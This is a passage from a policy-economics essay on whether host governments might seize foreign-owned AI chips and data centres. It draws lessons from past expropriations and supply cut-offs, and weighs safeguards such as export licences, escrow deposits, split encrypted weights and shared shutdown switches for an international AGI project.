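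Results from tests of research judgement are mixed. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and have trouble picking out the important findings.

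Some of the missing knowledge is about the site itself. McNulty's engineers learned the quirks of a large cluster by running it. In July, Epoch AI found little sign that models learn from playing the same complex board game repeatedly. Software that outsiders refuse to supply may be easier to replace than this knowledge. In another test that month, the best model scored 56 percent at rebuilding real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. A holder could use a copied model to write substitutes for some of the tools it had lost, but would still need engineers to keep the cluster running.

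## What past seizures and cut-offs show

Nobody has yet seized a frontier AI site, so evidence on how whoever seized one would cope has to come from other industries. Governments have taken foreign property hundreds of times, most often mines, oil fields, farms or ordinary factories, but in a few cases the new holders got equipment that needed parts or designs from the old supplier.

### Which industries governments seized

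Stephen Kobrin, a professor of management at the Wharton School, compiled the standard list of seizures of foreign firms in developing countries during the 1960s and 1970s. He counted all forced transfers in the same industry, country and year as one "act". Chile's takeover of its copper mines in 1971 therefore counts as one act, as would the seizure of a single bottling plant.

Other researchers have added earlier and later years, and the combined list covers 703 acts in 102 developing countries between 1922 and 2006. Manufacturing accounts for 24 percent of them, oil for 18 percent, infrastructure for 13 percent, mining for 12 percent, agriculture for 11 percent, and banking and insurance for 10 percent. More than half took place between 1970 and 1976, when there were at least 50 a year.

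A few governments did most of the seizing. Of the more than 300 governments that held power in the 79 listed countries, 28 carried out 374 of the 598 acts between 1960 and 1985. An investor's risk depended on its industry and on who was in power.

Seizures later became much rarer. Hajzler and Rosborough (2016), in *Government Corruption and Foreign Direct Investment Under the Threat of Expropriation*, found 162 acts of expropriation in 44 developing countries between 1990 and 2014, or six to seven a year. Resource industries accounted for 44 percent and public utilities for 11 percent, both more than their shares of developing countries' output. Venezuela carried out almost a quarter. Counting acts ignores how much each investor lost, but Hajzler (2012), in *Expropriation of foreign direct investments*, compared the counts with the sums investors claimed in arbitration and found broadly the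 same patterns.

Seizures in resource industries tend to be more common when high commodity prices make the assets worth more. If AI follows the same pattern, the risk will be greatest during a chip shortage like that of early 2026, when rents for old chips were rising.

Hajzler and Rosborough also found that weak protection for investors is associated with more seizures only in countries with above-average corruption. They suggest that people there suspect past officials of taking bribes to give investors good deals, which new governments then cancel. Guinea took back iron-ore rights from the mining company BSGR amid allegations of such bribery. A government that wants to undo its predecessor's deal may not think much about future deliveries.

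A data centre's halls and power plant resemble a utility's, but its servers are more like a high-technology manufacturer's equipment, so past seizures and cut-offs in manufacturing are the most relevant to chips.

### Whether changing technology protected manufacturers

Mining and oil fit Vernon's argument well, but many manufacturers have to keep improving their products. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined whether this protected them. Kobrin started with 203 large American companies that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad. He excluded oil and mining companies, conglomerates he could not classify, industries such as aircraft that mostly export from home, and companies without factories in developing countries, leaving 128 to survey. His data cover 563 subsidiaries in 49 countries.

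Kobrin measured bargaining success by how much of each subsidiary the American parent owned. Many developing countries pressed foreign companies to sell part of their subsidiaries to local investors, so a parent that still owned everything had probably bargained well. But ownership can't exceed 100 percent, so a company that barely kept full control scores the same as one that could have won much more. Kobrin therefore used Tobit regression, a statistical method for data with a ceiling.

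He found that bargaining power explained ownership in manufacturing, but that companies did not steadily lose power as they had in mining. Host countries could become the stronger party where technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to the parent's factories elsewhere. Companies lost power very slowly, and could even gain it, where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries. Research spending seemed to matter more than the links between factories, though the two often went together.

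Host countries had little chance of doing the research themselves. In 1982, American parent companies spent $37.6 billion on research and development at home. Their subsidiaries in developing countries spent $260 million, less than 1 percent as much.

Kobrin's study is the best statistical support for the view that continuing innovation protects an investor, but it is indirect. He compared industries and countries instead of following each subsidiary over time, so he had to infer how bargains change. Ownership also doesn't capture what a host country gains through taxes or rules about local suppliers. A third of the subsidiaries were in Brazil and Mexico, although his results changed little when he allowed for this.

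More seriously, the sample contains only subsidiaries that still existed, so it leaves out companies that had left a country because they couldn't agree with its government. The best-known was IBM, which left India in 1978 even though computers were changing faster than almost any other product.

### Computers in India and Brazil

IBM supplied most of India's computers in the 1960s. Many were 1401s, a model from 1959 that customers in other countries had stopped using. IBM reconditioned them in Bombay and rented them out. In 1973 India passed a law that required many foreign companies to reduce their stakes in Indian subsidiaries to 40 percent. Two of IBM's competitors, ICL of Britain and Burroughs of the United States, accepted Indian partners. IBM insisted on full ownership and left the country, even though India had demanded better terms without seizing anything.

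A state company, CMC, took over maintenance of the old IBM machines. India also needed new computers to replace them, and it had far more choice than it would have had ten years earlier. Joseph Grieco, in *Between Dependency and Autonomy* (1982), attributes much of India's progress to changes in the world industry. Minicomputers and microprocessors had let many smaller companies enter a business that IBM used to dominate, and India could buy from these companies. A state manufacturer led the local industry at first, but private Indian companies soon overtook it with machines built around imported microprocessors. IBM returned in 1992 through a joint venture with the Tata group.

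Fast technical change helped the host in this case. It made IBM's old machines obsolete, but it also produced competitors who were glad to replace IBM.

In 1977 the Brazilian agency that controlled computer imports rejected IBM's plan to make a small computer in Brazil, before IBM had built anything for the project that the government could seize. The agency reserved that part of the market for Brazilian companies, several of which began with designs licensed from smaller foreign firms. Emanuel Adler's *Ideological "Guerrillas" and the Quest for Technological Autonomy* (1986) gives much of the credit for this policy to a group of technical experts inside the government who wanted Brazil to depend less on foreign technology. Foreign companies could still make large computers in Brazil, and IBM continued to do so. It probably didn't leave Brazil, as it did India, because it had a profitable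 business there to protect.

By the mid-1980s Brazilian companies had about half of the country's computer market, but their customers paid high prices. The economists Eduardo Luzio and Shane Greenstein later found that Brazilian microcomputers improved quickly but never caught up with foreign ones in performance for the price. The United States threatened tariffs on Brazilian exports in 1987, and Brazil stopped protecting its computer market in 1992, after 15 years.

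### Iran's F-14 fighters

Iran received 79 American F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution. The Shah's government had bought them, so the new government did not have to seize them. But the United States cut off support after Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage that November. Iran no longer had a legal source of spare parts and missiles, and the American technicians who had helped maintain the aircraft were gone. Iraq invaded less than a year later.

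Iran flew the F-14s throughout the eight-year war. Mechanics stripped some aircraft to keep others flying, local workshops learned to make some of the parts, and smugglers brought in others. The United States broke its own embargo in 1985 and 1986 by secretly selling Iran missiles and parts for other weapons in the Iran-Contra affair. Nobody outside Iran knows how many F-14s could fly at any one time. American wartime estimates were low, while later histories based on Iranian pilots' accounts give much higher numbers.

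The US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006. The Pentagon then stopped selling surplus parts and had the retired aircraft shredded to keep useful parts from reaching Iran. Israel destroyed some of Iran's F-14s on the ground in June 2025, more than 45 years after American support ended.

Even if only 20 of the 79 aircraft could still fly after 40 years, the fleet would have shrunk by an average of 3.4 percent a year, close to the rate assumed earlier for a mine. Iran could also make good use of old fighters in the 1980s because Iraq's air force was not much more modern. Those fighters would have been far less useful against the newest American or Israeli jets.

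### Foreign-owned airliners in Russia

Russian airlines rented most of their Western aircraft from foreign leasing companies, many of them based in Ireland. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, European Union sanctions gave the owners until March 28 to end their leases. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and support. On March 14 Russia passed a law that let its airlines register the aircraft in Russia and keep flying them. The owners recovered some aircraft, but more than 400, worth about $10 billion, stayed in Russia.

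The cut-off came before the seizure, which matters a lot for the argument that the prospect of future investment deters seizure. As long as Russian airlines expected to lease more aircraft, they had good reason to honour their contracts. By mid-March they could expect no more aircraft or parts whatever they did, so the value of cooperating, as the no-seizure rule defines it, had fallen almost to zero, and they had little left to lose by keeping the aircraft they had.

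Russia's airlines then coped better than many people expected. They carried 111 million passengers in 2021, 95 million in 2022 and about 112 million in 2024. They took parts from grounded aircraft and bought others through intermediaries. Reuters found customs records showing that at least $1.2 billion of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023.

Some of the newest aircraft were the hardest to keep flying. By late 2024 about half of Russia's Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets were out of service, largely because Russian workshops could not fully overhaul their American engines. Older models were easier to maintain. Russia's own replacement airliners fell years behind schedule.

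Russia also later paid for some of what it had taken, through state-backed insurance settlements that compensated several of the owners from 2023. The leasing company AerCap received $645 million for 17 aircraft and some spare engines. The settlements gave the airlines clear ownership, so they could fly the aircraft abroad without the risk that a foreign court would impound them. In June 2025 a London judge ruled that the leasing companies' own insurers owed them more than $4 billion for aircraft still missing. Most of the loss therefore fell on insurers, who had no future deliveries to withhold.

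### Control of Arm China

Arm, a British company that designs the processors in nearly all smartphones, sold 51 percent of its Chinese subsidiary to a group of investors in 2018 for $775 million. Arm China licensed Arm's designs to Chinese customers. In June 2020 its board voted 7 to 1 to dismiss the chief executive, Allen Wu, but he refused to leave. He was the company's registered legal representative and held its official seal, which a Chinese company needs to sign contracts and to change its registration.

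Wu controlled Arm China's staff, bank accounts, legal identity and contracts with Chinese customers, but he had very little hardware to hold. He still needed Arm's new processor designs, because phone makers want a better one every year or so. SemiAnalysis reported in 2021 that Arm was withholding its newest designs from Arm China. Arm China also promoted processors of its own, but it continued to license Arm's technology throughout the dispute.

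Arm depended on Wu as well. China provided about a fifth of Arm's revenue, and Arm reached customers there mainly through Arm China. A complete cut-off would have stopped that income and given Chinese chip designers a strong reason to move to RISC-V, a rival instruction set that anyone can use for free.

Wu kept control of Arm China for 22 months. His legal control ended in April 2022, when the board appointed two new chief executives and the authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative. Arm's owner, SoftBank, wanted to list Arm on the stock market and needed reliable accounts from Arm China. The month before Wu lost control, Arm had moved its shares in Arm China to a company controlled by SoftBank and kept only an indirect stake of about 5 percent. When Arm went public in 2023, it warned investors that it did not control Arm China, which supplied about 24 percent of its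 revenue.

Arm's control of future designs was not enough to end the dispute before local officials settled it. That control may still have influenced the outcome, since Chinese customers and investors had little reason to want a licensing company that had fallen out permanently with its licensor.

### The division of Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes basic chips such as diodes and transistors, which carmakers use in large numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. In September 2025 the Dutch government invoked its Goods Availability Act because it was concerned about how Wingtech was running the company and about Europe's chip supply. The order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, business or staff for a year. In October an Amsterdam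 court suspended Wingtech's controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, as a director of Nexperia. It also placed nearly all of Wingtech's votes under independent administration, so Wingtech still owned its shares but could no longer use them to run the company.

The Dutch authorities got control of only half the production process. Nexperia makes its wafers, the silicon discs that contain the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, about 70 percent of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that packages and tests the chips. Local managers kept control of that plant. China's government blocked exports from it in October 2025, which left carmakers short of parts, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending it wafers. China soon eased its ban and the Dutch government suspended its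 order in November, but the court's measures stayed in force and the two halves of the process remained separate.

Both halves then looked for substitutes. The Chinese unit began searching in the last quarter of 2025 and found Chinese manufacturers that could make larger wafers, each holding 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips. It reached risk production, an early stage of commercial output, in July and August 2026. The unit's head, who has an interest in sounding optimistic, told Yicai Global that its three main product lines would have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year. Competitors seem to have taken some of the unit's customers in the meantime. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

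The dispute has since moved further into the courts. Wingtech is suing in Dongguan for 8 billion yuan and the return of its control of Nexperia, and a court there has frozen 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, which it accuses of building a competing supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). Wingtech rejects all the allegations, according to *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (Global Times, 2026).

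On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court confirmed that the officials it had put in charge of Nexperia could look for investors to buy a majority or minority stake. It also ordered Wingtech not to interfere and set fines of up to €300 million if it did. Wingtech told the Shanghai stock exchange that the officials wanted it to keep the Chinese plants while outsiders took control of everything else. Evertiq reports that the officials deny trying to split the company, but say that Wingtech and the local managers have already separated the Chinese part in practice. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China.

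Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. So far, neither side's cut-off has made the other concede. Both sides have survived for more than a year, partly because Nexperia's chips use mature technology that many factories can produce.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Pace of technical change | Dependence on the old partner | Alternative suppliers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
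| Computers in India | Fast | High at first, then falling | Many, from several countries | IBM left in 1978; Indian companies filled much of the gap; IBM returned in 1992 |
| Computers in Brazil | Fast | High for large computers, lower for small ones | Smaller foreign firms that licensed designs | Local companies grew but did not catch up; policy ended in 1992 |
| F-14s in Iran | Slow | Very high | Smugglers and local workshops | Fleet shrank, but some aircraft lasted over 45 years |
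| Airliners in Russia | Slow | High, especially for new engines | Intermediaries in other countries | Traffic recovered by 2024; Russia paid some owners |
| Arm China | Fast | High on both sides | Few; its own designs and RISC-V | Arm gave up its direct stake; chief executive lost control after 22 months |
| Nexperia | Slow | High on both sides at first | Many | Two separate supply chains; lawsuits continue |

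None of these holders gave back what it held because its supplies ran out. Those in slow-changing industries lasted longest because old equipment or designs were still good enough. Brazil's computer makers also survived, but they needed protection from foreign competition. Of the six cases, Arm China is the most like an AI project in its need for regular new designs, and its dispute was the shortest of those that ended with the holder losing control. But Wu was an individual executive whom Chinese officials could replace, so his case is weak evidence about how long a government could hold out.

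### The seizures that never happened

These cases probably make cut-offs look weaker than they are. A government that expects a cut-off to ruin its plans will usually leave the assets alone, so the seizures that cut-offs deter are missing from the record. The governments that do seize assets are more likely to be those with stockpiles, other suppliers or little need for the latest technology.

Suppose that 100 governments host foreign equipment, and that a cut-off would badly hurt 90 of them but not the other ten. Suppose also that two of the 90 and five of the ten seize the equipment. A historian who studies those seven seizures will find that five of the governments, or 71 percent, coped with the cut-off, although only 10 percent of all the hosts could have.

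Looking at cut-offs that had some other cause can reduce this problem. The United States stopped supporting Iran's F-14s because of the hostage crisis, and the West cut off Russia's airlines because of the war in Ukraine. Neither Iran nor Russia chose the timing because it was ready to run its aircraft alone. They are better guides to how an unprepared holder copes than cases in which the holder chose to start the dispute. But these are only two cases, and both involve aircraft, which last for decades.

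Successful threats do occasionally leave evidence. Bolivia's abandoned plan to seize its gas industry in 2006, mentioned earlier, is one example. In a milder case in 1985, Mexico, which normally required local partners, allowed IBM to own a new computer plant outright in return for more investment and other concessions. In both cases the government wanted something it could not easily get from anyone else.

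But the absence of seizures does not prove that a threat worked. Foreign companies may have kept their most valuable work at home, as the 1982 research figures suggest, so the host had little worth taking. Investors who expected trouble may have stayed away. Some hosts could also get what they wanted through taxes instead. Kobrin partly avoids the selection problem because his sample consists of subsidiaries that companies still held, but he can't show which of these reasons explains why any one of them was not seized.

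### What carries over to AI chips

A holder of AI chips could use many of the methods that kept Iranian and Russian aircraft flying. Chips of the same model are interchangeable, so engineers could strip parts from broken servers to repair others. The holder could also buy spares through intermediaries. A holder that needs only a fixed amount of computing is like an airline on domestic routes closed to foreign competitors.

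An AI site would need much larger quantities, however. The $1.2 billion of parts that Reuters traced to Russia over 14 months comes to about $1 billion a year for a whole national airline industry. A one-gigawatt AI site has $30 billion of servers. Replacing 9 percent of them each year would cost $2.7 billion a year, and replacing all of them over five years would cost $6 billion a year. Smugglers can move a lot of chips, but a frontier site would need them to do so continuously.

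The aircraft cases have no real equivalent to competition with other AI developers. At a decline of 3.4 percent a year, Iran's fleet would take about 20 years to halve. At the latest growth rate of world computing capacity, a fixed stock of chips would lose half its share of that capacity in under nine months. The Dongguan plant needed about that long to find new wafers and begin limited production, even though it was making simple chips with mature technology.

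India's experience with IBM applies only partly to AI chips. India could turn to competitors in several countries, and no government coordinated them. AMD gives the Gulf states an alternative to Nvidia, but the US government controls exports from both. A holder would be in India's position only if a supplier outside American control could deliver good chips in large numbers. The experience of Chinese developers under export controls suggests that Huawei can't yet do that. If AI chips change so much that new companies in other countries can enter the market, the chips' fast depreciation could eventually weaken today's suppliers.

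Whoever seized an AI site would probably also have trouble with its newest hardware, as Russia has had with its newest engines. A server with eight H100s is fairly self-contained, and many engineers know how to repair one. Nvidia's newest systems link dozens of chips in a liquid-cooled rack, and fewer people outside the supplier and the large cloud companies have experience running them. The most valuable chips on a seized site might therefore be the first to stop working.

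Chip suppliers could face the same order of events as in Russia. If Washington stopped deliveries to a host over an unrelated quarrel, such as the host's ties with China, the host would have less reason not to seize the chips already on its land. It would still have some reason not to seize them if it expected the cut-off to be temporary.

The Arm and Nexperia cases show that a contributor's leverage over the holder depends heavily on what it needs from the holder. Nvidia needs little from a site once the buyer has paid for the chips. A cloud company with its own servers, customers and data there is closer to Arm's position, because stopping its contribution would also cut off its own income.

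## Whether contributors would stop, and how contributions can be staged

The no-seizure rule assumes that a contributor never sends more chips to a holder that has seized some. The holder may doubt that the contributor would really stop, because stopping won't bring back the seized chips and the contributor may lose a good customer.

### What stopping costs the contributor

Suppose a contributor makes $2 billion a year from a site after paying for interest and replacements. At a discount rate of 10 percent, leaving for good costs it $20 billion. Servers the holder has already seized don't affect the decision, because they are lost whether the contributor stays or leaves. It will leave only if it expects the holder to seize the next batch too. That expectation makes the threat to leave credible in the Thomas and Worrall model, where a company no longer trusts the host after a seizure and stays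 away to protect itself.

A chip designer has less reason to stop. Nvidia has its money once it delivers the servers, and after a seizure it could sell new ones to both the owner and the holder. If anyone stops the deliveries, it will probably be the American government, which would also have reasons to hesitate. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (BIS, 2026) mentions a renewed Emirati promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also mentions the revenue that the exports could bring American technology companies.

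American officials might also worry about pushing the host towards China. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described this fear in late 2024, when officials were debating whether to cap chip exports to the Gulf. The fear would be greater once the host had a large stock of American servers to offer Chinese customers.

American restrictions can also be short-lived. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them within weeks, according to ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026). But the United States has restricted chip sales to China for four years, at considerable cost to Nvidia, so it can evidently sustain a cut-off against a rival. An ally might hope for milder treatment, although seizing American property would strain the alliance.

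The United States tried to make such a threat automatic with the Hickenlooper Amendment of 1962, which required it to suspend aid to any country that seized American property without taking steps to pay for it. The government applied the law to Ceylon in 1963. But after Peru seized an American oil company's fields in 1968, President Nixon avoided applying it by treating the dispute as still under negotiation. Congress later gave the president more discretion. A law can make a cut-off more likely, but a government that doesn't want one will look for a way to avoid it.

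### Getting several contributors to stop together

Suppose three companies each earn $1 billion a year by supplying similar servers to a host. If one stops supplying after a seizure, the other two can take over its orders and earn $1.5 billion each, so the host loses little. All three would be safer if they always stopped together after a seizure, but each would rather keep selling while the others stop.

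Stopping new servers from going into use is easier when the contributors supply different things. If a host needs one company's processors, another's memory and a third's software, any of the three can do it. Much of the AI supply chain works this way. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that many steps in the chain have only one to three companies, whereas each type of dual-use nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Nvidia and AMD make similar chips, but the American government can stop both from selling them.

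No government could give such orders to all the members of an international project. Belfield proposes a treaty that would allow only countries with certified regulation of frontier AI to import advanced chips. It could define a breach in advance, so members would have less to argue about afterwards. The treaty would be much less effective against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

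Contributors can also arrange their finances so that a seizure hurts many parties. In Moran's account of Chilean copper, Kennecott insured its loan to the El Teniente mine with the American government and sold lenders in Europe and Japan claims on the mine's future copper sales, but Chile still nationalised the mine.

### Why forgiveness weakens the threat

Two years after a seizure, the holder's chips would be out of date and the contributor would be missing a profitable market, so both might gain by resuming the arrangement. Economists call this renegotiation. The prospect of it weakens the contributor's threat to stop, because a holder that expects a new deal in two years expects only two years of losses. The two sides can't easily prevent renegotiation by promising never to deal with each other again, since both would later want to break the promise.

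The effect is large for chips. Assume again that they lose 35 percent of their earning power a year, that both sides discount the future at 10 percent, and that the holder can run them as well as the contributor could. When the cut-off ends, the holder returns what is left of the chips and goes back to receiving its old share of the earnings.

| Length of the cut-off | Share the holder needs to refrain from seizing | Earnings needed, as a multiple of the contributor's cost |
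|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 85% | 6.5 |
| 2 years | 73% | 3.7 |
| 5 years | 51% | 2.0 |
| 10 years | 35% | 1.5 |
| Permanent | 22% | 1.3 |

A holder that expects the contributor to forgive a seizure in two years is as hard to restrain as one that expects not to need the contributor after two years, because neither expects to lose anything from the seizure after that.

Forgiveness does less harm if the holder has to pay for it. The $30 billion of servers in a one-gigawatt site earn $17.4 billion a year, of which a cooperative holder gets $3.9 billion. In today's money, two years of seized earnings would be worth about $23 billion to the holder, compared with $7 billion from cooperating. A fee of roughly $19 billion at the end of the second year would cancel the gain, and the holder would be willing to pay it because being readmitted is worth about $39 billion. But a contributor eager to return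 might settle for $5 billion, and a holder that expects this will still seize the servers.

Past cases give little idea of what readmission would cost. Russia's payments to aircraft owners, for example, did not restart deliveries.

### Quotas and licences

A yearly quota limits what a host can seize, but the chips accumulate. If chips lose 35 percent of their earning power a year, constant deliveries eventually build a stock worth almost three years of new chips. At 20 percent, the stock is worth five years. The UAE's original quota of 500,000 chips a year would eventually have given it the equivalent of 1.4 million to 2.5 million new chips. A smaller quota would put less at risk, but the host would also have less to lose from a cut-off.

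When every shipment needs a licence, supply stops if officials do nothing. The July 2026 rule reversed this for approved recipients in the UAE, who can now keep buying until Washington intervenes. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, explain that the buyer and every end user must be on the approved list, which covers government agencies but not state-owned companies in general. The United States could therefore remove one offender from the list without cutting off the whole country. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports critics' fears that G42's computing power could end up rented to China, which is the kind of breach that a selective penalty suits.

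G42 and Core42 have a weaker position than the others on the list because their approval runs out in April 2027 unless BIS extends it. If G42 seized a tenant's servers before then, Washington could punish it by letting the approval lapse. An expiry date makes a cut-off more credible, but it can also encourage a seizure, because a company that already expects to lose its approval has little to lose by acting just before it expires.

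Licences do not protect the chips already on the site. They also expose the host to the risk that a supplier will refuse to renew them for reasons unrelated to the host's conduct.

### Ownership and payment in stages

A cloud company that owns its chips on foreign soil can't physically stop the host from keeping them, but it can sue in other countries and try to collect from the host's property there. The UAE already has large investments in the United States, and its promise to match spending on its own data centres would add to them as those data centres grow. Williamson compared arrangements like this to an exchange of hostages. If a host had matched a $44 billion site with $44 billion of American data centres, seizing $30 billion of servers would put more of its money at risk than the servers had cost.

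This protection requires the United States itself to freeze or seize foreign property, which could frighten other investors. It also exposes the host to losing its money over an unrelated dispute. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central-bank reserves in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The freeze shows that such threats are real and why some governments want fewer assets in the West.

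If the host instead pays for each batch of chips before it ships, the risk passes to the host, and the supplier can then hold up the host.

Investors can pay in stages too. Darwin Neher's *Staged Financing: An Agency Perspective* (1999) models a start-up that depends on its founder's skills. If an investor supplies all the money at once, the founder can threaten to quit unless the investor accepts a smaller return. The threat is strongest early on, when the business owns hardly anything the investor could sell. Over time the founder's ideas become machines, designs and other assets that keep some value without the founder. The investor therefore pays in rounds, so that the assets from earlier rounds can serve as collateral for later ones. If the investor could sell those assets for 30, the founder can't force the investor to accept less than 30.

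Neher's solution works only if the investor can seize the collateral. In a foreign data centre, the holder physically controls the chips, so each round of investment strengthens the holder. Staged finance suits a site in a country whose courts would let a lender repossess the chips. Even there, chips are poor collateral for a later round because they lose 20 to 35 percent of their value a year, whereas the assets in Neher's model accumulate.

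### Chips and money held by a third party

A holder could deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it by seizing the site. Patell and Guest consider such an escrow in *Demonstrating Restraint* for a different purpose, reassuring rivals worried about US AI. They argue that paying money the United States could never recover would do little to reassure anyone, because a government planning to exploit its advantage gains a lot from being trusted and would pay as readily as an honest one. A deposit is better because the government gets it back only if it behaves.

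Patell and Guest see problems with this as well. If the deposit comes back on a fixed date, a government can wait for the refund and attack the next day. The amount is also hard to set. A sum small enough for politicians to accept today may become trivial once AI has transformed the country's economy.

Suppose a country with an annual output of $500 billion deposits $20 billion, or 4 percent of that. If its economy doubled every year, the deposit would be worth about 0.1 percent of annual output after five years. The country would have to double the deposit every year to keep it at 4 percent. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.

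They also suggest depositing the chips themselves. A government could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If the government broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The deposit would never need a refund date, since the government could use the chips while they were in escrow. The chips would need regular replacement, but their value would depend on the same technology that might make a cash deposit trivial.

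A government with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. To prevent this, the third party would have to destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed a breach, so that the government would have to attack both its victim and the third party at the same time. The third party could also keep the chips or demand a higher rent, as any holder could. Escrow with a small, trustworthy country would therefore still leave a hold-up problem, though perhaps a less severe one.

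### Forethought's proposal for an international project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation that combines several of these ideas. Forethought is a research group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the training.

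The United States would put up 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would contribute 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules on training frontier models. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs. Votes would be allocated according to equity, except that companies and individuals would have none.

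Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The founders' agreement is the more important check. If companies bought all of the 23 percent and those votes disappeared, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds, but it would still need five other founders to agree.

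Selling equity in stages lets investors refuse to pay for the next training run, but this would hardly restrain the United States, which could replace everything the other founders pay by raising its own contribution by 29 percent. The other founders have more leverage through their chip industries. Forethought notes that they could threaten to withhold lithography machines and other chipmaking equipment. Even so, a cut-off could take years to hurt a country that already had a large stock of chips.

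Forethought mainly fears that the United States would take full control of the data centres after the project had created AGI. It might then no longer need the other members' money, engineers or chips. The proposal therefore adds physical safeguards that don't depend on the value of future contributions. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to shutdown switches, and the members would hold separate parts of the encrypted weights.

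Spreading out the data centres prevents any host from seizing more than half of the computing power by acting only on its own territory. But half may be enough to run and improve a finished model, especially if the other half shuts down.

Forethought based the plan on Intelsat, an international organisation founded in 1964 to run a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes but needed another 12.5 percentage points from its partners for important decisions. The founding agreement committed the United States to negotiate permanent terms later, and in 1973 it accepted a 40 percent limit on its votes. The dominant member honoured its promise to share power, but it also always had a use for its partners, because a global network needed ground stations in other countries.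 Forethought's treaty would also be temporary, lasting until five years after AGI or 2045 at the latest, but by then the strongest member might not need the others.

### Encrypted weights in several hands

The project would encrypt the weights so that nobody could read them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. Forethought suggests using Shamir's secret sharing. In a simple version, the decryption key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Someone who knows one point on the line learns nothing about that height, because lines through the point can cross the axis anywhere, but someone who knows two points can work it out. For nine founders, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine and give each founder one point. Any six could then recover the key, while five together would learn nothing about it.

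This would prevent a host from reading a stored copy of the weights. It gives much less protection once the members unlock and run the model, because an ordinary server needs the decrypted weights. Special hardware could keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip, but a government with physical possession of the chips and plenty of time might still extract them. If four members lost their points or refused to provide them, the other five could not unlock the stored weights, so four members could hold up the rest by refusing.

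### Shutdown switches

Unlike an embargo, a shutdown switch makes a seizure much less valuable from the first day. But if the switch needs an outside signal to turn the chips off, the holder, who controls the building, could disconnect it. A safer design would make the chips stop unless they regularly receive new permission, so cutting the connection would also shut them down. The permission system would have to be built into the chips and resist tampering. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that related hardware could take several years to develop. They note that nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised use, but these restrain individual officers, not the state that owns the weapons.

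The members with access to a switch could also abuse it. Shutting down a one-gigawatt site costs its owners about $37 million a day in interest and lost value on the servers alone, so any founder could threaten a shutdown to demand more votes or a bigger share of the profits. The press owner in Klein and colleagues' example could make the same kind of threat, but here nine parties could each make it.

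Requiring more than one member to agree would reduce this danger. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2 percent chance each year of wanting to misuse the switch. Suppose also that if the United States seized the project, each of the other eight would have a 50 percent chance of daring to use it. If they all decide independently, the results are as follows.

| Members needed to shut down the site | Yearly chance of misuse | Chance of a shutdown after an American seizure |
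|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 96% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 86% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 14% |

Under these assumptions, requiring two or three members prevents most misuse and still gives a good chance of a shutdown when one is needed. The two-thirds rule for unlocking the weights would be far too strict for the switch. But allies would probably influence one another, so joint misuse would be more likely than the table shows, and the United States might pressure all eight at once.

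The newsletter version of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that the United States might refuse to give other countries a switch at all. Forethought therefore also describes a milder arrangement, in which each founding member owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. A member that misused this power would bear most of the loss itself, so its threats would be less useful for extortion. But if the United States seized the project, the other members could destroy only their own chips, and the American share would keep running.
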